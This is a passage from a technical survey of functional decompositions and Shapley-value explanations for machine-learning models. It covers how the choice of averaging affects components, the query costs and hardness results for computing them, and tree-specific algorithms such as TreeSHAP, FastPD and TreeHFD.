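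The last column adds half of the interaction to the main effect of x₁. Every row uses the same model, input and data, and a correlation of 0.3 is modest for a real dataset. The main effect of x₁ is still more than three times as large in the conditional row as in the marginal row. With a correlation of 0.8, its sign would also differ, since it would be −0.6 under the marginal definition and 1.8 under the conditional one.

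The conditional and hierarchical rows are based on different ideas, although they look similar. Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that Möbius inversion of conditional averages gives the hierarchical components only when the features are independent. For the toy function, the conditional main effects count the overlap between the features twice. The linear part of the function is x₁ + x₂, but the conditional main effects include 1.3·x₁ and 1.3·x₂, so the interaction subtracts the excess.

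The hierarchical interaction is also as small as possible, because the constant and the two main effects together form the best approximation to f without interactions, measured over the actual data. The output has a variance of 6.96, the marginal interaction 4.36, and the hierarchical interaction 3.04, or 44% of the output's variance. A smaller interaction helps an analyst who hopes to use only low-order terms. Ferrere and colleagues likewise note that the hierarchical decomposition generally leaves less variance to the higher orders.

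### True to the model or true to the data

Most of the debate has been about marginal and conditional averaging, and its terms come from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). Marginal averaging is true to the model because it records how the model responds to changed inputs, however unrealistic. Conditional averaging is true to the data because it only considers combinations of values that occur.

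The objection to marginal averaging is that it queries the model where there are no data. Suppose the correlation between x₁ and x₂ were 0.95. Among cases with x₁ = 2, x₂ would average 1.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.31. Marginal averaging would still draw x₂ from the whole population, so half of its queries would have a negative x₂, more than six standard deviations below that average. Nothing in the training data constrains the model's output at such points. Hiabu and colleagues point out that two models that agree on every realistic input can therefore receive different Shapley values. They cite a 2020 experiment by Slack and colleagues, who exploited this to hide the importance of protected features from such explanations.

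Conditional averaging has the opposite problem: it can credit a feature that the model ignores. Take a model that simply returns x₁, with the correlation back at 0.3. At the same input the conditional components are

f₀ = 0, f₁ = 1, f₂ = −0.21, f₁₂ = 0.21.

The model is a linear function of one feature and never uses x₂, yet its decomposition contains a main effect of x₂ and an interaction. The closed forms of Fumagalli and colleagues contain similar spurious interactions for linear functions of two correlated features. The value −0.21 is the correct average prediction among cases with x₂ = −0.7, so it describes what someone learns about the prediction by learning x₂, but it is wrong as an account of what would happen if x₂ changed and x₁ stayed the same.

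*True to the Model or True to the Data?* uses two real applications to argue that neither choice is right in general. An applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan presumably needs an explanation of the model. A biologist who trained a model only to learn which measurements are associated with a disease may prefer an explanation of the data.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) makes the choice depend on why the features are correlated. The value function becomes the average prediction after setting the features in S to their values, which may or may not change the other features. If x₁ and x₂ are correlated only because of a common cause, setting one does not change the other, and for a linear model the Shapley values equal the marginal ones. If each feature influences the other, they equal the conditional ones. If x₁ influences x₂ but not the reverse, then for the toy function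 v(1) = 1.9, as in the conditional calculation, and v(2) = −0.7, as in the marginal one. This yields 0.6, 1.3, −1.3 and −1.7, another valid list that adds up to −1.1. The approach settles the choice only if the analyst knows the causal structure, which a black-box model does not provide.

Hiabu and colleagues argue that no explanation can avoid both objections, because one that stays within the data must depend on the correlations and so can credit a feature that has no effect. This seems too strong for hierarchical orthogonality. For the model that returns x₁, the list f₀ = 0, f₁ = x₁, f₂ = 0, f₁₂ = 0 is the only one that meets the condition, so x₂ gets no credit. The same argument works for any feature the model ignores, whenever the conditions of Il Idrissi and colleagues hold. The definition also weights every input by its density, so the model's behaviour outside the data does not affect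 the components.

Hierarchical orthogonality also has drawbacks, however. The main effect of x₁ in the toy function contains a squared term that is not in the formula, and the size of this term changes with the correlation even if the model stays the same. If two features always have equal values, their effects cannot be separated using the data, and the decomposition is no longer unique. When the values are nearly equal, small errors in the data can presumably shift large amounts from one component to another. Il Idrissi and colleagues also name estimation as the first main obstacle to using the decomposition in practice, although Ferrere and colleagues have since found an explicit basis for it when the density is between positive bounds.

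Accumulated local effects, which Apley and Zhu proposed in 2020, also avoid distant queries. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) explains that the method divides the range of a feature into short intervals. For the cases in each interval, it moves the feature from one end of the interval to the other and averages the changes in the prediction. It then adds up these averages across intervals. For the toy function, this gives x₁ a main effect of x₁ + 0.3·(x₁² − 1), whose squared term is roughly half that of the hierarchical version. At the input, the main effects are 1 and −0.853.

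### The same model in two populations

A decomposition that depends on the population causes a further problem when an analyst compares two populations. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two hospitals, H and K, with different mortality rates. K may have healthier patients, or it may treat similar patients better. Economists separate such explanations with the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which assumes that outcomes depend linearly on the features. A natural extension to flexible models is to decompose each hospital's model using its own patients as the reference distribution and compare the components. If the relationship between patients' features and outcomes is the same in both hospitals, no component should differ.

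Quintero and colleagues show that comparing main effects between hospitals often finds a difference even when the models are identical. Suppose hospitals H and K both have the model f = x₁ + x₂, with independent features that average zero, except that x₁ averages μ in K. A main effect measures the deviation from the local average, so for x₁ it is x₁ in H and x₁ − μ in K. Averaged over H's patients, the K effect is μ lower than the H effect, so the analyst would report a difference in how x₁ affects outcomes when there is none.

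In this example the constants differ by +μ, so the errors cancel in the total, as they always do because both sets of components add up to f. Only the breakdown by component is wrong, and here that could be attributed to where each hospital sets its zero. When the model contains interactions, however, the curves themselves change. In another of their examples, which uses accumulated local effects, the model is x₁·x₂ in both populations, and x₂ averages 0 in H and μ in K. The main effect of x₁ is then flat in H and has slope μ in K.

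Quintero and colleagues prove that for any two different populations that meet a technical condition on their overlap, there is some function for which functional ANOVA makes this error. For features with discrete values, and under smoothness conditions, they prove that a decomposition is always free of the error only if it does not depend on the population's distribution. They conjecture the same for continuous features. Hooker's earlier version of functional ANOVA, which averages uniformly over a fixed range, meets this condition, but it queries the model at combinations of values that may never occur.

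An analyst comparing hospitals can use one reference for both, such as the pooled patients or a single baseline patient. Identical models then have identical components, but some queries will be unusual for one hospital or the other. The problem also affects explanations of single predictions. If μ is 0.5, a patient with x₁ = 1 has a main effect of 1 in hospital H and 0.5 in hospital K, even though the model and its prediction are the same.

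### Regions where the choice matters less

When the features are independent and do not interact, the definitions give the same main effects apart from the choice of baseline. Some researchers therefore divide the data into regions where correlations or interactions are weaker, and explain the model separately in each region.

Herbinger and colleagues do this for interactions with a method called GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects). It grows a decision tree over the features, choosing at each step the split that makes the effect curves of individual cases as similar as possible within each part. In the bicycle-rental data, the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day, so splitting on that feature gives each group a curve that fits its members better. The method works with marginal averages, accumulated local effects and Shapley values, and Herbinger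 and colleagues prove that it minimises the interactions of a chosen set of features. It is not designed to reduce the gap between marginal and conditional averaging.

*GRANITE* extends the idea to both sources of disagreement. Its toy model is

f = 3·x₁·x₂ + x₃ + 2·x₄,

where x₂ and x₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and x₄ varies around the value of x₃. Over the whole population, x₁ has a main effect of zero although it matters for every single case. A split on x₂ turns the interaction into a main effect, 3·x₁ in one region and −3·x₁ in the other. The correlation between x₃ and x₄ makes the conditional main effect of x₄ differ from the marginal one, because x₄ carries information about x₃. After a split on x₃, that feature is constant within each region and the difference disappears.

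On real data, the algorithm chooses splits that reduce a measured disagreement between two explanations. For interactions, it compares a feature's main effect with its full effect (the main effect plus every interaction that contains the feature). For the treatment of absent features, it compares marginal with conditional main effects. In the bicycle-rental data, the marginal and conditional curves for temperature and humidity differed most at low and high values. Splits on hour and temperature brought them close together.

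The table gives the average disagreement remaining on held-out data for three types of model, as a percentage of the disagreement without splits. Each level of splitting can double the number of regions, so three levels allow up to eight.

| Explanations compared | Model | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal and conditional main effects | Boosted trees | 36 | 16 | 11 |
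| | Neural network | 37 | 15 | 11 |
| | Random forest | 37 | 18 | 16 |
| Main effects and full effects | Boosted trees | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| | Neural network | 26 | 10 | 3 |
| | Random forest | 30 | 11 | 4 |

These are large reductions from a small number of regions, though a tenth or more of the disagreement between marginal and conditional main effects remains even with three levels. The bicycle data suit the method because a yes-or-no feature such as working day accounts for much of the interaction. *GRANITE* notes that the method works best when effects change abruptly and smooth changes may require many regions. The running function changes smoothly. Splitting its data at x₂ = 0 lowers the correlation only from 0.3 to about 0.19 in each half, and both halves still contain the product term.

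For smooth interactions, *GRANITE* can leave pairs intact and split only to remove interactions of three or more features. With this setting, the bicycle data needed a single split on working day, and the analyst could then plot the joint effect of hour and temperature as one surface per region. Each run reduces either interactions or the effect of correlations, and reducing both may take many more splits. The method's memory use grows with the square of the number of cases, so the bicycle analysis used a sample of 1,000.

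Each region also has its own reference distribution, so its components differ from those computed for the whole population and then restricted to the region. Two nearly identical cases on opposite sides of a boundary can have quite different main effects, even if the model gives them almost the same prediction.

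## How many queries a black-box decomposition needs

Whichever definition the analyst chooses, we measure the computation behind a black-box explanation by how many times the model has to run. Three things increase that number. First, there may be a great many components, and their number grows with the number of features. Second, each value v(S) is an average, and estimating it well takes many queries. How many depends only on how much the output varies and how accurate the estimate has to be, not on the number of features or the order of the component. Third, a component adds and subtracts several of these averages, so their errors accumulate, and the accumulated error grows with the component's order.

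### Counting components and queries

The table gives the number of components, including the constant, for models with 8, 20 and 81 features.

| Features | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to order 5 | All orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 37 | 93 | 219 | 256 |
| 20 | 211 | 1,351 | 21,700 | 1,048,576 |
| 81 | 3,322 | 88,642 | about 27.4 million | about 2.4 × 10^24 |

Suppose the analyst uses marginal averaging with 100 background rows, which are cases from the dataset whose values stand in for the absent features. Each v(S) then takes 100 queries. Möbius inversion builds f_S only from the values of subsets of S, so the components up to pairs need v only for the empty set, the single features and the pairs. For 20 features, that is 211 values and 21,100 queries, whereas the full decomposition takes about 105 million queries. At 10,000 queries a second, the components up to pairs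 would take about two seconds and the full decomposition almost three hours. With 81 features, the components up to pairs take 332,200 queries, or about half a minute, and the full decomposition is infeasible. A baseline needs only one query per value, which divides these query counts and times by 100.

When features are independent, computing a single component of order m takes 2^m expected values, regardless of how many features the model has. This follows from a more general result that Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025) prove in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* Conditional averaging needs the same number of values, but the analyst must also estimate the conditional distributions. Under hierarchical orthogonality, however, the main effect of x₁ at one input depends on the main effect of x₂ at many other inputs, so the analyst has to solve for whole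 functions.

If the analyst stops at pairs, the components may not add up to the prediction. The prediction itself takes only one query, and subtracting the computed components from it gives the sum of all the omitted ones. In the earlier function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the components up to pairs add up to 4 and the prediction is 5, so the interaction of all three features must be 1. With more features, the remainder combines many interactions, and it can be zero at an input where they cancel.

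A decomposition needs exponentially many queries when the user wants either a complete list of components that adds up to the prediction or Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value includes a share of every interaction involving that feature, up to the highest order. The same is true of n-Shapley values, so the nshap package evaluates all 2^d subsets even when the user wants only pairs. For plain components up to pairs, anyone could already get Ko's three properties by applying the formula directly, as long as 100 rows per value are enough.

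### Why the highest order needs every subset

No choice of queries avoids enumerating all 2^d subsets for the component that involves all d features. For example, if absent features are set to baseline values and the baseline b differs from x in every feature, the subsets correspond to 2^d different inputs, which are the corners of a box with x and b at opposite corners. Möbius inversion gives every corner a weight of +1 or −1 in this component.

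Suppose an algorithm stops with one corner unqueried, and take two models whose outputs differ by 10 at that corner and are the same everywhere else. The algorithm's queries return the same outputs for both models, so it gives the same answer for both. But the true component differs by 10, so the answer must be wrong for at least one of them. Choosing each query based on earlier outputs doesn't help, because those outputs are identical for both models. Queries away from the corners don't help either, because an unrestricted model's output at a corner can take any value, regardless of its outputs nearby. All 2^d queries are therefore necessary, and Möbius inversion shows that they are enough.

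If the output is a probability, the change cannot exceed 1, but one missing corner still leaves the component uncertain by up to 1, the entire range of the output. The argument also applies to marginal averaging over background rows if no two rows have the same value for any feature and no row shares a feature value with x.

The models that require this enumeration are unusual. One example is a model with 20 features that returns 1 at a single corner, where ten particular features take their values from x and the other ten take their baseline values, and returns 0 everywhere else. Its decomposition at x has 1,024 non-zero components, one for each group that includes those ten features. Each is +1 or −1, and they add up to the prediction, 0. An analyst who missed this one corner out of 1,048,576 would conclude that the model always returns 0.

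### How errors accumulate

Suppose the analyst estimates each v(T) from its own n random draws, and the output has variance σ² over the draws for every T. Each estimate then has variance σ²/n. The variances of independent errors add up whether the terms have plus or minus signs, and f_S has 2^|S| terms, so

variance of the estimated f_S = 2^|S| · σ²/n.

With σ = 1 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.14 for a main effect, 0.2 for a pair, 0.57 for a component of order 5 and 3.2 for one of order 10. Estimating a component of order 10 as accurately as a single value of v takes about a million times as many queries, because it requires 1,024 values, each with 1,024 times as many draws.

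The sum of the components gives no warning of this, because it equals the prediction exactly however poor the estimates are.

If every subset uses the same background rows, the estimate of f_S is an average over rows, where each row contributes the component computed with that row as the baseline. The errors in the different values of v are then correlated and may partly cancel. For the toy function x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂ at (1, −0.7), with independent standardised features, the variances (before dividing by n) are as follows.

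| Component | Separate draws | Shared rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main effect of x₁ | 15 | 9 |
| Main effect of x₂ | 6.16 | 6.96 |
| Interaction | 15.16 | 9.96 |

Sharing helps with two of the components and slightly hurts the third, but it helps far more with interactions that the model does not contain. If no interaction in the model includes all the members of S, every row contributes exactly zero to f_S, so the estimate is zero even with a single row. Separate draws would instead give a random number of the size calculated above.

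This matters for the remainder left after subtracting all components up to pairs. In the sum of those components for 20 features, v(∅) is added once for the constant, subtracted once for each of the 20 main effects and added once for each of the 190 pairs, so its total weight is 1 − 20 + 190 = 171. Each single-feature value has a weight of −18. With separate draws, σ = 1 and n = 100, the sum has a standard error of about 19, which makes the remainder meaningless. With shared rows, the remainder is exactly zero for a model with no interactions above pairs.

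However, sharing rows does not help with strong high-order interactions. If the model is the product of all its features, each equally likely to be −1 or 1, the errors in different values of v are uncorrelated even with shared rows. The variance is therefore 2^|S|/n for every S except the full set, the same as with separate draws.

*Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (Katar, 2026) bounds how much Möbius inversion can magnify errors across all components together. For each feature, the inversion keeps the value without the feature and subtracts it from the value with the feature. Each of these steps multiplies the Euclidean norm of the errors by at most the golden ratio, about 1.618, so d features multiply it by at most the d-th power of that ratio. The limit is about 123 for ten features and 15,127 for twenty.

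Katar also considers a Fourier transform over the subsets, which does not magnify errors. But apart from scaling, each of its coefficients is a group's interaction averaged over every possible set of other known features, whereas f_S is the interaction when no other feature is known.

Averaging also makes Shapley values easier to approximate than high-order components. A Shapley value is a weighted average of changes in v, with weights that add up to 1. An analyst can estimate it from a random sample of these changes, and the error depends on their spread and the sample size, with no extra factor for the number of features. The highest-order component is a signed sum of 2^d terms, so estimating it from a sample means multiplying the sample average by 2^d, which multiplies the error by the same factor.

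### Hardness results for SHAP

For many kinds of model, decomposition still takes exponential work even when the analyst can read the model's weights as well as its outputs. Researchers usually measure this difficulty against a class of counting problems called #P. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, and no known algorithm does this in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size.

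*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the features are independent, computing exact Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's expected output, up to polynomial factors. One direction is immediate, because subtracting the sum of the Shapley values from f(x) gives the expected output.

For the other direction, let each feature take its value from x with probability θ and a random value otherwise. The average output is then

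Σ θ^k · (1 − θ)^(d − k) · v_k, summed over k = 0, …, d,

where v_k is the sum of v over all subsets of size k. Averages for d + 1 different choices of θ give d + 1 linear equations, which determine every v_k without going through the subsets one by one. Shapley values give equal weight to subsets of equal size, so these sums are enough. To get the score of one feature, the analyst applies the procedure to the remaining features twice, once with the chosen feature fixed at its value in x and once with it random.

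Expected outputs are easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing them is #P-hard for logistic regression, even if every combination of feature values is equally likely. It is also #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid units, because each unit is a logistic regression.

Even the lowest-order components can be hard to compute exactly. Barceló and colleagues study a family of scores that weight the subsets differently. At one extreme, all the weight falls on the empty set, and for independent features the score is the main effect, v(i) − v(∅). They prove that a method for computing such scores exactly would also yield the expected output in polynomial time. Computing exact main effects for the probabilities of a logistic regression is therefore #P-hard too.

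With d features, all the difficulty is in computing averages exactly over 2^d or more combinations. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 18,500 random queries are enough to estimate an average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, for any number of features. The difficulty also depends on the scale of the output. On the log-odds scale, a logistic regression has only main effects, and a short formula gives all of them.

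Baseline values involve no averaging, so any difficulty in computing Shapley values with them comes from the subsets. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that the computation is still hard for several kinds of neural network and for tree ensembles that classify by vote. The proof for neural networks uses weighted voting. Suppose each feature holds some votes, the model returns 1 when the total reaches a quota, and one feature has a single vote. This feature can change the model's output only if some group of the others holds exactly one vote less than the quota. Deciding whether such a group exists is subset sum, a classic hard problem.

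A feature never affects the prediction if and only if every component containing it is zero. Deciding whether a feature has any non-zero component is therefore hard, although computing a single main effect takes two queries and computing a single pairwise interaction takes four.

The table summarises their results for features that follow a hidden Markov model, a family of distributions that includes independent features and any finite dataset.

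| Model | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles for regression | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Tree ensembles that classify by vote | hard | hard | hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units | hard | hard | hard |
| Recurrent neural networks | hard | hard | hard |

Under conditional averaging, exact Shapley values can be #P-hard to compute even for very simple models. Van den Broeck and colleagues show this for a model that returns the value of one feature, with a dataset as the distribution, even though the expected output takes only one pass over the data. Low-order components are tractable here too. To find v(S), the analyst averages the output over the rows that match x on the features in S, so the component for a pair of features takes four such averages. In practice, few rows may match.

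Whether Shapley values are tractable to compute can depend on fine details of a model's structure. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that marginal Shapley values are hard to compute for neural networks whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, even with a single hidden layer. They take polynomial time if the layers' width stays below a fixed limit, however many layers there are. The proof converts a narrow network into a tensor train, a chain of small tables that an algorithm can multiply in sequence. *Interaction Tensor SHAP* (2025) finds the same divide for Shapley–Taylor interaction indices, which score groups of features. These indices are efficient to compute from a tensor train but #P-hard for general networks of tables.

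All of these are worst-case results. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified SHAP* that #P-hardness does not determine how long the computation takes for a particular network. Their algorithm computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on a Shapley value by handling many subsets at a time, and it finishes in one step if the network is linear. But both this algorithm and the conversion to a tensor train need access to the weights, so neither can be used on a black-box model.

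### Assumptions that lower the cost

**Low order.** If the model has no interactions above order k, the values of v for subsets of at most k features determine the complete decomposition, and therefore the Shapley values. The number of these subsets grows roughly as d^k, which is polynomial in d for fixed k. With k = 3, 20 features and 100 background rows, the decomposition takes 135,100 queries. Whether the assumption holds depends on how absent features are treated. A sum of functions of two features each has no baseline or marginal components above pairs, but it can have conditional ones, just as the model that returned x₁ had a conditional interaction between x₁ and x₂.

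Real models seem to satisfy the assumption only approximately. Ferrere and colleagues observe that first- and second-order components often capture most of the output variance for the tabular datasets and models they tried, though they use the hierarchical decomposition, which favours low orders. Higher orders account for more of the variance in language models. Katar computed the value of every subset of words in 24 twelve-word sentences for six models that judged sentiment, and found that interactions of three or more words accounted for 14% to 27% of the variance.

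**Sparsity** means that only a few components are non-zero, whatever their order. Suppose a model with 20 features has only a constant and one interaction of unknown order. The analyst queries x, then x with each feature in turn reset to its baseline value, and then the baseline itself. The output changes exactly when the reset feature belongs to the interaction, and the difference between the outputs at x and at the baseline gives the interaction's size. This takes 22 queries instead of about a million. When there are several interactions, their changes overlap, and recovering the interactions requires more elaborate algorithms.

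A model can also be simple without being low-order or sparse. If the features are independent and the model multiplies one factor per feature, then

f_S = v(∅) · Π (v(i)/v(∅) − 1), multiplied over all features i in S,

provided that v(∅) is not zero. For 20 features, 21 values determine all 1,048,576 components, even if every one of them is non-zero.

This is an extreme case of **low rank**. If we divide the features into two groups, we can arrange the values of v in a table with a row for each subset of one group and a column for each subset of the other. The table's rank is the smallest number of simpler tables that add up to it, where each entry in a simpler table is a row factor times a column factor. Katar proves that this rank exceeds the rank of the table of interactions between the two groups by at most two. If 20 features have no interactions among three or more features, dividing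 them evenly gives a 1,024-by-1,024 table with a rank of at most 12. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) uses this kind of structure to replace the exponentially long list of values with a compact network of tables.

Low rank does not guarantee that a few queries are enough. A model that returns 1 at a single corner and 0 at every other has rank 1, but telling it apart from a constant can take a million queries. An analyst who can only query a model also cannot confirm that it is of low order, because its output at an untested corner may not fit the low-order pattern. In a sum of shallow decision trees, however, the depth of the trees guarantees a limit on the order.

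## What methods gain from knowing the model's structure

A decision tree of depth 6 sends each input through at most six yes-or-no questions, each about one feature, to a leaf that holds an output value. Whether an input reaches a given leaf therefore depends on at most six features, even if the dataset has 81. The tree has at most 64 leaves, and each leaf can contribute to at most 2^6 = 64 marginal components, so a sum of 100 such trees has at most 409,600 non-zero components. A black-box model with 81 features has about 2.4 × 10^24 candidates. An analyst who can read the trees knows in advance which components to compute, and needs less computation for each average.

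### How trees turn averages into counts

Each leaf corresponds to a box, with an interval of allowed values for each feature on the path to it. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, use this to write the marginal value function of a tree as

v(S) = Σ c · [x_S lies in the box] · (share of background rows whose other features lie in the box), summed over all leaves,

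where c is the leaf's output value and the square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The share does not depend on x, so the analyst can count it once and reuse it for every prediction. Someone with only query access doesn't know the boxes, and has to run the model on all the background rows again for each new prediction and each subset S.

Hiabu and colleagues prove that the marginal components of a sum do not depend on how the sum is initially written, so one can decompose each tree separately and add the results. In their example, the model is the sum of two trees, one that splits on features 1 and 2 and another that splits on features 3, 4 and 5. Decomposing the model as a single function of five features takes 2^5 − 1 = 31 averages, one for each non-empty group of features to average over. Decomposing the trees separately takes 3 averages for the first and 7 for the second,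 or 10 in total, and none of them runs over more than three features. Both trees have depth 2, so no path in the second tree involves all three of its features, and their three-way interaction must be zero.

One algorithm for xgboost, a widely used library for boosted trees, goes through each tree once and handles all subsets of the tree's features together. For each subset, it follows the branch that x takes at any split on a feature in the subset. At other splits, it takes both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training cases that went that way. This gives a value of v for every subset, and Möbius inversion converts these values into the terms of the decomposition. For pairwise interactions, the running time was similar to that of the TreeSHAP implementation in xgboost.

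On the bicycle-rental data, the complete list of components shows the effect of temperature as well as the effect of working days on the hourly pattern. Temperature has a positive main effect, and its effect is slightly stronger in the afternoon and on non-working days. Hour and temperature also interact more strongly on non-working days, a three-way interaction that an analyst who looked only at pairs would miss.

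Hiabu and colleagues also tested removing a protected feature by deleting its components. They simulated salaries for men who worked 40 hours a week on average and women who worked 30. Each weekly hour added 1 unit of salary, and being male added another 20. A fair model would keep the difference of about 10 that comes from the hours and drop the 20 for being male.

| Median difference between the sexes | Full model | Refitted without sex | Components with sex deleted |
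| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | 29.79 | 29.79 | 10.57 |
| Census income data | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Refitting didn't help in the simulation because hours and sex were so strongly correlated that the new model could recover the effect of sex from hours. Deleting the components removed almost exactly the right amount. On the census data, the two approaches differ less, and nobody knows the true causal structure, so it is unclear which result is fairer.

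### When the layout of the tree changes the answer

The branch weights in that algorithm are convenient, but they differ from the shares in the formula for v(S) because the training cases that reach a split have already been sorted by the splits above it. If one of those earlier splits was on a known feature, the weight partly conditions on that feature. Whether this happens depends on the order of the tree's splits.

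Suppose two binary features, x₁ and x₂, each equal 1 half of the time and agree 80% of the time. The model returns 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. One tree can compute this by splitting on x₁ first, and another by splitting on x₂ first. If x₁ = 1 is known and x₂ is absent, the first tree sends the case to the branch with x₁ = 1, where 80% of the training cases have x₂ = 1, so v(1) = 0.8. The second tree splits on x₂ at the top, where only half of the cases have x₂ = 1, so v(1) = 0.5. The components at (1, 1) are as follows.

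| Rule | Constant | x₁ | x₂ | Interaction | Shapley value of x₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Branch weights, x₁ asked first | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Branch weights, x₂ asked first | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Marginal | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Conditional | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Hierarchical orthogonality | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The two trees give the same output for every input, yet the Shapley value of x₁ is three times as large in one as in the other.

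This matters in practice because the default version of TreeSHAP in xgboost and LightGBM, another boosting library, uses branch weights. Liu and colleagues call this version path-dependent TreeSHAP and prove that its error relative to the marginal Shapley values can persist even with unlimited data. They also decomposed xgboost models on 96 public datasets and found that branch weights changed the average size of at least one leading component by more than 30% in 33 of them. In one census model, the correct shares gave a slightly positive interaction between age and being a husband during prime working age, and an interaction near or slightly below zero for wives. Branch weights made both interactions zero.

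A second version, interventional TreeSHAP, uses the background rows correctly but goes through all of them again for each prediction. Liu and colleagues' FastPD algorithm avoids this by first sending the background rows down each tree. For each subset of the features on the path to a leaf, it stores a list of the rows that would reach that leaf if the tree skipped its splits on those features. To explain a prediction, it then only looks up the lengths of these lists. With 20 trees of depth 5 and seven features, FastPD took 1.26 seconds to explain 8,000 cases using 8,000 background rows. Interventional TreeSHAP took 295 seconds, and direct averaging took almost four hours.

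FastPD also returns v for every subset, and therefore every marginal component. TreeSHAP returns only Shapley values or, optionally, the n-Shapley values for n = 2, which cover single features and pairs. The R package glex, which grew out of the work of Hiabu and colleagues, now uses FastPD by default, according to its manual, *Global Explanations for Tree-Based Models*, by Wright, Meyer and colleagues. If the user caps the order of the components, glex also returns the remainder for each case.

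### TreeHFD: solving for hierarchical components

Counting is enough to compute marginal components, but hierarchical components must be solved for together. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) does this with one least-squares problem per tree. The method works as follows for a tree with three thresholds on x₁ and two on x₂.

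1. Collect the thresholds for each feature. They divide x₁ into four intervals and x₂ into three, and together they form a grid of 12 cells, usually finer than the tree's own boxes.
2. Assign an unknown number to the constant, to each interval and to each cell. This makes 1 + 4 + 3 + 12 = 20 unknowns.
3. Require the numbers to add up to the tree's output at every data point.
4. Require each main effect to average zero over the data, and the interaction to average zero within every interval of x₁ and every interval of x₂.
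5. Find the numbers that come closest to meeting all these requirements, repeat for every tree, and add the results.

Step 4 applies hierarchical orthogonality to intervals instead of exact values. It needs only the number of data points in each cell, not a density estimate. Bénard proves that the estimates converge as the data grow, and that a feature with no effect on a tree has no components in that tree. But the grids differ between trees, so the orthogonality is only approximate for the whole ensemble.

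The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of data points and exponentially with the depth of the trees. By default, the method computes only components that involve at most two features. For random forests, whose trees are usually deep, Bénard removes the splits below a chosen depth and averages the predictions below that depth.

The main test uses six Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. The true function is

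sin(2π·x₁) + x₁·x₂ + x₃·x₄.

Its hierarchical main effects include 0.4·(x² − 1) for each of x₁ to x₄, the same kind of squared term as in the toy function. Bénard trained an xgboost model with 100 trees on 5,000 noisy observations and compared the estimated components with the exact ones under each definition. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Method | Compared with | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ and x₂ | x₃ and x₄ |
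| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TreeHFD | Hierarchical | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| TreeSHAP | Hierarchical | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| TreeSHAP | Marginal | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| TreeSHAP | Conditional | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| glex | Marginal | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

TreeHFD and glex each come close to their own target. Surprisingly, TreeSHAP is mostly closer to the hierarchical components than to either of the definitions its users usually have in mind, except for the main effect of x₂. Bénard has no theoretical explanation for this. The example of the two trees may partly explain it. Averaging the two rows for branch weights gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1, exactly the hierarchical row, so an ensemble that mixes different layouts might come close to the hierarchical components. But the match is specific to that input. At (1, 0), the average interaction is −0.25,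 while the hierarchical one is −0.4. As the number of observations increased from 1,000 to 10,000, TreeSHAP's total error stayed between 1.2 and 1.3, while TreeHFD's fell from 0.55 to 0.14.

Bénard also applied both methods to xgboost models for nine public datasets with 4 to 81 features. TreeHFD's fitted components, none involving more than two features, reproduced between 97% and 99.9% of the variance of the models' outputs (the reconstruction R²). This is good evidence that boosted trees on tabular data are close to low-order, at least under the definition that favours low orders most.

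Important interactions had correlations of at most 0.07 with their own main effects under TreeHFD, while the largest such correlations under TreeSHAP ranged from 0.13 to 0.90. In the Californian housing data, the interaction of longitude and latitude accounted for 16% of the output variance with TreeSHAP, compared with 4% with TreeHFD. Much of the TreeSHAP interaction was actually a main effect of longitude, which peaked at San Francisco.

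TreeSHAP's main effects are also noisy, which matters most to someone reading a single prediction. Two houses at the same longitude can have visibly different "main effects" of longitude. This happens because TreeSHAP computes effects only up to pairs and spreads the trees' higher-order interactions over the smaller groups, as the n-Shapley values did in the three-feature example. Branch weights alone cannot cause these differences, because v(S) still depends only on the known features.

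An analyst who wants higher-order Shapley interactions for a few predictions can use TreeSHAP-IQ, an extension of TreeSHAP. Bénard reports that in the simulated example it took a few seconds for one prediction but several hours for 5,000, while TreeHFD took under a minute for all 5,000. All of these methods need the trees' thresholds and leaf values, and Bénard notes that proprietary software doesn't always make them available.

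### Purification: moving averages between tables

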